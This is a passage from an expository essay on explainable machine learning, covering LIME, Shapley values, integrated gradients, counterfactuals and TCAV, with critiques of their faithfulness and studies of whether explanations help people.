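One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots, closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians wondered whether a knot's signature, an algebraic property, was connected to certain geometric properties. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They measured how strongly the loss responded to each input and found that three mattered most. The mathematicians formed a conjecture from these, revised it after finding counterexamples, and proved the result:

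|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, the slope is a new quantity calculated from the inputs that mattered most, vol and inj are other geometric properties, and c is a constant. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would still be valid if the network's accuracy had been due to chance.

Duede's other case is a network that predicted the locations of aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these three relevant. Duede argues that an improved theory using them must be justified by its fit with physics and data, regardless of what the network was doing.

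Opacity was still an obstacle to forming the conjecture about knots. The 78% accuracy showed only that a connection probably existed, and the mathematicians needed to know which inputs mattered. Duede replies that they could have found this out by trying different combinations of inputs, without looking inside the network. That is true, but this too would have reduced what-opacity.

Durán comes close to Duede's position when he discusses drug discovery. In 2020, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version of the system that only analyses data, with no biomedical theory built in. He says researchers should believe its suggestion only after relating it to other knowledge of the disease and running clinical trials.

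Treating a network's outputs as hypotheses does not help when the network leads people to ignore something important. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, register 600 million collisions a second, and sorting algorithms keep about 100 of them. Creel reports that physicists were considering deep learning for this task, and that some called the change "a nightmare". Physicists can use other methods to analyse the collisions a network keeps, but nobody will ever look at the ones it discards. A collision that revealed unknown physics might not resemble anything in the training data. Keeping and checking a random sample of the discarded collisions would help physicists estimate the overall error rate, but would probably miss a very rare kind of event.

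## How explanations are computed after training

Researchers have developed many post hoc methods, including the kind of sensitivity measurement the knot mathematicians used. Most explain a single prediction, and many are feature attributions, which score each input by its contribution to the output. Every method requires the user to make a choice that can change the explanation.

### LIME

A complicated function may look simple close up. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses this idea by fitting a simple model g to the outputs of h around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. For a text classifier it goes as follows:

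1. Split the text into words. (For an image, use patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make a few thousand altered copies, each with some of the words deleted at random.
3. Run h on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
5. Choose the linear model g, using at most K words, that minimises the sum of π(z)[h(z) − g(z)]² over the copies.

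LIME gives the user K words, each with a positive or negative weight. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

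The main choice is the neighbourhood, which σ controls. For example, the graph of the small network for the cars bends at 4,000 pounds, close to a car of 3,900 pounds whose prediction we might want to explain. A line fitted to the network's outputs at 3,800, 3,900 and 4,000 pounds has a slope of −5 mpg per thousand pounds. A line fitted to five equally weighted points between 2,900 and 4,900 pounds has a slope of −3.7. Each line is the best fit for its own neighbourhood, and nothing in the network determines which neighbourhood is right.

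For tables of numbers, the standard version of LIME also divides the values of each input into four ranges, and g receives only whether a copy's value falls in the same range as the original's. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, point out that the method then fails if σ is very small. Only copies in the same ranges as the original count, and because g receives identical inputs for all of them, it can do no better than a constant.

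The choice of pieces also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No list of patches can explain that label, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount they add to the winnings. Because that amount depends on who has already joined, each player's share is the average of the amounts they add across all possible joining orders.

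Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to machine learning under the name SHAP. The players are the inputs, and what they share out is the difference between the prediction and the model's average output. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the output to expect when only the inputs in S are known, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

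Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction when combined with the base value, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But the theorem applies only once someone has chosen v. A trained model usually can't run with inputs missing, so the user has to decide how to fill them in. There are two common ways:

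- observational: v(S) = E[h(X) | X_S = x_S]
- interventional: v(S) = E[h(x_S, X_rest)]

Suppose the case is a loan applicant and S contains only their age. The observational version averages the model's output over people of that age. The interventional version averages the output over people of all ages, after changing each person's age to the applicant's and leaving their other answers unchanged.

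### Two features that always agree

A bank asks applicants whether they have a job (x₁) and whether they receive payslips (x₂). In its records the two answers always match, and half of the applicants answer yes to both. The learned model simply returns the first answer, so h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case without the bank. For an applicant who answers yes twice, the input is (1,1) and the values are:

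| Known inputs | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. Everyone in the records who receives payslips has a job, so the observational average of h given x₂ = 1 is 1. The interventional average sets x₂ to 1 for everybody but leaves x₁ unchanged, and half of the applicants still have x₁ = 0.

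With two inputs there are two joining orders, each with a weight of one half. The observational scores are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25
φ₂ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

and the interventional scores are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
φ₂ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.5.

The interventional scores show which inputs the function uses. The model ignores payslips, so they score zero. The observational scores reflect what information the data carry about the output. Knowing that an applicant receives payslips is as useful for predicting the model's output as knowing that they have a job, so the two inputs get equal credit. If the bank replaced its model with one that returned x₂, the interventional scores would swap, but the observational scores would stay at 0.25 each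 because the two models agree on every applicant in the records.

### Which version to use

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version, but because that version is hard to estimate, they approximated it with the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, because a program's inputs are causes of its output, however the corresponding facts are related in the world. On their view, researchers should therefore measure what one input does by setting it and leaving the others unchanged. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the observational values.

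The objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on cases that can't occur. In the bank example, it uses h(0,1), the output for someone who has payslips but no job. Training doesn't directly constrain the model's outputs in such cases, so the scores may depend on outputs that never occur in use.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested one case of each kind. For loans, they trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by each type of score. They then set the features to their average values one at a time, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster in the interventional order. This is unsurprising for a model of this type, because the interventional score is by definition the change in the model's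 output (before conversion to a probability) when a feature is moved to its average.

The other test concerned genes. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gave credit to genes that the model had passed over. (A different training penalty, which makes the model itself spread its weights over correlated genes, also helped.)

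Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years from four measurements that did not include body mass index. The observational scores still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with measurements the model did use, such as waist size. They suggest that such scores could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its makers had excluded. But the scores would mislead a rejected applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responded to, because they can credit something the model never received.

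Either version needs a great deal of computing, because n inputs form 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates a sample of the sets and finds the scores by a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. But LIME gives most weight to copies close to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives most weight to sets that contain nearly all of the inputs or hardly any. According to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), people mainly use the interventional version.

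### Gradients and integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP only need to run the model, while gradient methods need to differentiate it. This is easy for a neural network because training already computes similar derivatives. The simplest method returns the gradient at the case x, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input. For the small car network, it is −5 mpg per thousand pounds at 3,000 pounds and −2 at 5,000. For an image, the gradient has a number for every pixel, which software can display as a map.

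The gradient can be zero even for an input that made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

h(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 rather than 1 if x were 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the case with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has moved:

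IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂h(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. The input changes by 2, so its score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. The scores always add up to h(x) − h(x′). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of h(x) − h(x′).

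The user has to choose the baseline. In the example, a baseline of 1 instead of 0 would give x a score of zero, since the output is the same at 1 and 2. With a black baseline for images, any black pixel scores zero because it matches the baseline, even if the network recognised the object by its black colour.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by listing conditions that a good attribution should meet and arguing that no other method that follows a single path from baseline to case meets them. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of conditions, each of which does single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

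Such proofs only help someone who already accepts the conditions. Suppose that h(x₁, x₂) is the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0,0) and the case is (1,3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the case, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley calculation switches the inputs from their baseline values to their case values one at a time. The output stays at 0 after the first switch and rises to 1 after the second, so each input scores ½ when averaged over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

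Attributions can still help find mistakes. When the same team applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to a design flaw that made the network treat atoms of the same type alike if they had the same kinds of bonds.

### Counterfactual explanations

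A rejected applicant may care less about scores than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as "if you had also had savings, the bank would have approved the loan". To find one, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes a search for the input x′ that minimises

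λ [h(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants and d measures how far x′ is from their actual input x. The algorithm raises λ until h(x′) is close enough to y′.

The user must choose the distance d. The article illustrates this with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The goal is to find the nearest input that would get an average prediction. One distance adds up the squared changes to the variables, while the other divides each change by how much that variable typically differs between students.

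| | Actual input | Nearest by squared changes | Nearest by scaled changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | grades 3.7, exam 48.0, white | grades −1.6, exam 45.9, white | grades 3.7, exam 32.4, white |
| Student B | grades 3.3, exam 28.0, Black | grades 5.3, exam 28.9, white | grades 3.3, exam 33.5, white |

The squared distance treats one grade point like one exam point, although grades vary much less, so it produces a counterfactual with a negative grade average. Scaling each variable by how much it varies solves this. Student B's race changes under both distances, which is evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. Student A's race stays the same, but that doesn't show that race was irrelevant to the prediction for A, because a counterfactual shows only some of what an output depends on.

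A single case can have several counterfactuals. Under rule A, which approves anyone with at least two yeses, an applicant who has only a job could qualify by getting savings or by having repaid a loan, and the two changes are equally small. The article recommends giving people several counterfactuals, since some will describe changes they can't make.

The nearest input may also be impossible. For the applicant with a job and payslips, it is (0,1), the same impossible case that caused problems for interventional Shapley values. With images, this kind of search often finds a barely visible change that makes the network give a completely different label. The algorithms in common use also aren't guaranteed to find the nearest input. Günther and colleagues note that they search locally for a nearby point with a different label, so smaller changes might also have worked.

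### Concepts

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed TCAV to test things that pixel scores can't show, such as whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes. The user runs pictures of striped things and some random pictures through the network, and records the outputs of the units in one layer. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two groups of recordings, and the direction at right angles to its boundary represents "striped". For each of many zebra pictures, TCAV then calculates whether changing the layer's outputs slightly in that direction would raise the network's zebra output. The score is the fraction of pictures for which it would, so 80 pictures out of 100 gives a score of 0.8.

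Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The user chooses the layer and the example pictures, and the pictures may not capture the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The direction may have reflected the clothes in the pictures, such as suits and ties, more than the job of chief executive.

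### Guarantees for simple models

For linear models, several of these methods provably recover what the model does. If h(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the gradient is the list of weights. The interventional Shapley score of input i is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the input's average, and integrated gradients gives the same score if the baseline is the average case. For Google's line and the heaviest of the seven cars, the score is −4.6 × (4.42 − 3.599), or −3.78 mpg. This is the difference between the line's prediction for that car, 13.67 mpg, and its average prediction, 17.45 mpg.

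The guarantee for interventional SHAP extends to additive models, which have the form h(x) = b + h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ), where each hᵢ can be any curve. In these models, learning the value of input i changes v by the same amount in every joining order, hᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of hᵢ, so this amount is the input's score. The observational version lacks this guarantee when inputs are correlated. In the two-feature example, the observational scores were equal even though the bank's model is linear with weights of 1 and 0.

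LIME's guarantee is looser. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when h is linear, LIME's average coefficient for each input is proportional to the input's true weight. But the factor depends on σ and on where the case falls within its range, and for some settings an important input disappears from the explanation. Their longer analysis, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), shows that LIME correctly ignores inputs that a linear model doesn't use, but can give misleading results for models that cut the input space into boxes, as decision trees do. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME's score for a word under a linear model is roughly proportional to the word's weight times its value in the document.

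These results are useful checks, since a method that failed on a linear model would be hard to trust on anything else. But people can read a linear model's weights directly, so they have little need for LIME or SHAP there. Günther and colleagues make this criticism and also prove that such explanations carry very little information for large classes of complex functions.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

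Researchers continue to find new uses for these methods. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses SHAP scores to monitor deployed models before the correct answers are known. A change in the pattern of scores may indicate distribution shift. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses Shapley values to audit models for unequal treatment, and compares the interventional and observational versions on four prediction tasks from United States census data.

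The 2017 article on counterfactuals proposed them partly to meet the aims of the European Union's data protection regulation without explaining a model's internal logic. Article 86 of the Union's later AI Act includes a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods for explaining single predictions could satisfy this right. They suggest that developers should also have to disclose how simple or stable the model is, or show that the explanation holds throughout a region of similar cases.

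## Whether an explanation describes the model

Post hoc methods always produce an explanation, but the explanation may misdescribe the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such errors are unavoidable and that courts and hospitals should therefore use models that people can read directly.

### Rudin's dilemma

In terms of the learned model h and its explanation g, the argument runs:

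1. Either g agrees with h on every input or it doesn't.
2. If it does, people can use g in place of h, and they never needed h.
3. If it doesn't, g is wrong about h for some inputs.
4. Nobody tells the user which inputs those are.
5. So the user can't trust g in any particular case, and g gives them no reason to trust h.

Rudin considers an explanation method that agrees with the model 90% of the time. One in ten of its explanations is then wrong, and a defendant who is given one can't tell whether it is correct.

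Step 2 holds only if g has to cover every input. The function g(x) = 35 − 5x cannot replace the small car network for heavy cars, but it is still right about the light ones. Step 4 is also weaker than it looks, because anyone who can run h can compare its output with g's for the case in question.

Rudin's more serious point is that g can give the same outputs as h for different reasons. In the bank example, the model looks only at whether an applicant has a job, but the explanation "it approves people who receive payslips" agrees with it on every applicant in the bank's records. Comparing outputs on those applicants would not reveal that the model ignores payslips.

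Rudin thinks an explanation misdescribed COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to predict whether police will arrest someone again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Since race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, a linear approximation could give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. COMPAS could still treat racial groups differently without using race as an input. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

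An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map shows which parts of a picture a network relied on, but not how it used them. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical.

### Rationalisation and idealisation

In 2021 Babic and colleagues made the related charge that post hoc explanations are rationalisations, meaning plausible reasons produced afterwards that may not be the real ones. The philosopher Will Fleisher restates the charge as an argument that post hoc explanations probably don't provide much understanding, because they compute a different function from the model and match its outputs imperfectly. Fleisher accepts that they have both faults, but denies that this stops people from understanding a model, because many good scientific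 models have the same faults.

His main example is the ideal gas law, which falsely assumes that gas molecules don't interact. This assumption makes the law simple and indicates that the interactions hardly matter under ordinary conditions. LIME simplifies in a similar way by giving most inputs a score of zero. In one well-known case, it showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation left out nearly everything about how the classifier calculated, but developers could learn from it that the classifier would probably mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

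The comparison is weak because physicists know when the gas law fails, while someone reading a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when the explanation fails. A zero from LIME can also mean less than a zero in the gas law, because if the user asks for six words, the seventh gets a zero even if it mattered almost as much as the sixth. Fleisher concedes that these methods are not yet well supported in many of their present uses. He claims only that nothing rules out their giving real understanding, which is compatible with Rudin's advice not to rely on them in court today.

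In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez also denies that understanding requires complete accuracy. A subway map changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which helps passengers find their way, but it must have the right lines, stations and intersections. An explanation that names the wrong input fails by the same standard as a map with a missing station. Páez requires an explanatory model to be as faithful as possible, to have its limits stated openly and to suit its users. The second condition in effect fixes step 4 of Rudin's argument, because it requires the maker of g to say where g fails.

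An explanation's faithfulness to the model can conflict with its usefulness to people. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of tools for spotting fake reviews, warns that users may find faithful explanations opaque or arbitrary. The explanations people find useful may have little to do with what the model did.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an inherently interpretable model simplifies the world, just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies another model, so anyone who accepts one kind of simplification should be willing to accept the other. The argument is convincing for a scientist who wants to learn about the world and will test the result. It is less convincing for a rejected borrower. If the bank decides with a scorecard, the scorecard is the reason for the decision, however badly it predicts who will repay, whereas a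 simplified copy of a bank's neural network may not show why the network rejected the borrower.

### The comparison with human experts

Ghassemi and colleagues warned that doctors might read too much into an AI system's explanation because it fits what they already believe. Oh replies that human experts have the same bias and often can't access the thinking behind their own judgements. If these limitations disqualified an explanation, Oh argues, we would also have to reject the experts' explanations and rely only on explicit if–then rules.

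Psychologists have good evidence that people's accounts of themselves can be wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. But Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people are more accurate when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain it later.

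These findings support Oh against anyone who trusts an expert's explanation but rejects a model's merely because it comes after the decision. They don't show that either explanation is accurate. If a doctor's stated reasons are partly guesswork, that is a reason to check the doctor's record of diagnoses, and a network's record should be checked for the same reason. People also want stated reasons to justify a decision, which a list of influential inputs can't do by itself. A judge's written reasons, for example, must justify the ruling whatever went on in the judge's mind, and a higher court can overturn the ruling if they don't.

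Oh points out that researchers can test an explanation of a network more thoroughly than they can test a person's account of their own thinking, because they can inspect the network's internal states and run it again under altered conditions.

### Randomising the network

An explanation of what a network learned should change if someone destroys what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output and working back. After each layer, they recalculated the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals.

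Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, stayed the same even when the entire network was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines the objects in a picture.

The positive and negative scores from integrated gradients stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. The method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network computes. A map that shows the bird is therefore poor evidence that the network relied on the bird.

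In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, because it highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The original failures may therefore be partly due to photographs with a single prominent object, where a trained network and an edge detector would highlight mostly the same pixels. Passing is also weak evidence of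 faithfulness, since a method that produced new random noise for every network would pass too.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

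The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

This score needs careful interpretation because the COMPAS data have only seven inputs and the researchers set k to 5. Any two lists of five from seven must share at least three inputs, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and lists drawn at random would average 0.71. Stricter measures showed more disagreement. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared the top 11 words and counted how many held the same position in both lists. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten did.

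LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The rankings of individual pixels by integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, had almost no correlation (0.001).

Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they may measure different things. A gradient of zero can correctly describe the effect of small changes to an input, while integrated gradients correctly describes the effect of the whole change from the baseline. But practitioners treat the scores as competing measurements of the same thing. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

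Explanation methods can agree and still describe the model wrongly. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, work in much the same way, so they may make the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much. Networks trained this way may be easier to explain, but users could no longer treat the agreement as independent confirmation. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

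### Recent tests of faithfulness

Most recent tests remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the output changes. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability when the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top words remain. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a restaurant review is negative, and an explanation ranks "cold" and "rude" highest. If the probability falls to 30% without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If it falls to 80% with only those words, sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

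A second explanation of the same review might score 0.5 and 0, which is worse on one measure and better on the other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that published measures also reverse each other's rankings. Which explanation counts as more faithful therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied such measures to 100 decisions by a small text model. LIME and Kernel SHAP did better than random scores and better than removing one word at a time. The second result is to be expected, because if either of two words is enough for the model, removing just one changes nothing. The test also favours LIME and Kernel SHAP because they derive their scores from removing words. The results also depended on how the words were removed. On one task, replacing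 each removed word with a mask symbol lowered Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.658 to 0.584.

Like interventional Shapley values, these tests run the model on unnatural inputs, in this case texts full of gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection more generally. Its definition of faithfulness requires scores to predict the effects of valid changes to the input. It argues that gradient methods fail to do this because they measure tiny changes when people care about larger ones, and that removal methods make invalid changes.

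Another way to test scores is to alter the features they refer to and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features inside a language model. In the version that used a linear classifier, SHAP's scores gave some idea of which features mattered, with a correlation of 0.256 with importance as measured by altering the features. They did not show whether features pushed the output up or down, since their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.410.

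### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Many people want explanations so that they can tell when a model is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often participants whose first answer was right switched to a wrong answer suggested by an AI. Participants without experience of AI switched 73.3% of the time when the suggestion came with a written explanation. Experienced participants switched 36.9% of the time with written explanations and 59.0% of the time with bar charts. The researchers did not test these differences statistically.

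Professional training may not be enough to protect people from being misled by a biased model, even when its predictions are explained. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of AI predictions, some from deliberately biased models. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops was small enough to be due to chance, even though the explanations could have revealed that the models were relying on the wrong things.

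Explanations can help people with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Few people know which words suggest a review is fake, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative. Most people can already tell this from the text, so the explanations added almost nothing.

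Explanations may also help when people can check them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking system quoted the relevant evidence and described how it supported the verdict. Participants who saw these explanations relied on wrong verdicts no more than people who saw none, whereas earlier studies had found that fluent summaries misled readers. Such an explanation can be useful without being faithful, because readers can check the claim against the evidence without knowing how the system reached its verdict.

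Confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped. In one of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made participants more accurate. Adding an explanation to the prediction made them more confident but no more accurate.

Few of these experiments measure whether people come to understand the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people identified birds with the help of an AI system. Deliberately wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially if they weren't experts. The explanations may have given people a false idea of how the system worked or only changed how much they trusted it, and their accuracy at naming birds doesn't show which. To test understanding, researchers would need to ask people to predict what the system will do next.

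## Mathematical limits on explaining complex functions

One argument seems to show that many learned models can't be explained. People use machine learning because nobody knows a short rule for f, the function they want to model. If f has no short rule, a model h that closely matches it has none either. People can follow only short rules, so nobody could follow an explanation of h.

But a short rule may exist even if nobody knows it yet. The mathematicians who studied knots started with a connection that nobody could write down and eventually found an inequality that fits on one line. In the aftershock case, three physical quantities were nearly enough to reproduce the network's predictions.

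The complexity of h can also differ from that of f. Many things affect a car's fuel economy, but Google's line has only two parameters. The chest X-ray networks relied partly on markers in the images, which are easier to describe than the signs of an infection. In other cases, h is more complex than f. The networks that Adebayo's team trained on shuffled labels memorised most of them, although there was no relationship left to learn.

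### Simple models that match complex ones

If a short rule predicts as well as a network, people can use the rule instead. Rudin describes three rules that use age, sex and the number of earlier offences to predict whether police will arrest someone again within two years. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can take in more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin reports that on tables of meaningful variables, such as criminal records, complex models often do no better than simple ones if people prepare the data well. She suggests this is because data often allow many models to predict about equally well, and the larger this collection (the Rashomon set), the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

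Rearrest is hard to predict, so two models may tie at a modest score because neither can do much better. Results on other tabular data are mixed. Hoadley's scorecard slightly beat a neural network, but Breiman's random forest beat logistic regression on the hepatitis records. For photographs and ordinary language, nobody has found rules this short that compete with large networks.

For language, researchers have instead tried to make a large network partly readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained to make its predictions through labelled concepts. Guide Labs compiled more than 33,000 concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the model's layer just before the output, each concept raises or lowers the score of each possible token. These contributions add up exactly to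 the final score, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to it.

Steerling-8B's benchmark performance was within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. Guide Labs also trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing and found that the concept layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. These are the company's own figures. Because the other models used more computing, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

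Steerling-8B's concept layer holds only 4% of the parameters. A user might see that a concept such as "contract law" raised the score of a word, but an ordinary network with billions of weights determines how active that concept is. Part of the prediction also bypasses the labelled concepts. Steerling-8B is evidence that a language model can have a readable final step with modest drawbacks, but not that the whole function has a short description.

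### The compression argument

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) makes the idea of a short rule exact by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. Rao proves that if an explanation g is significantly less complex than h, then g and h must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute h, so h would be no more complex than g.

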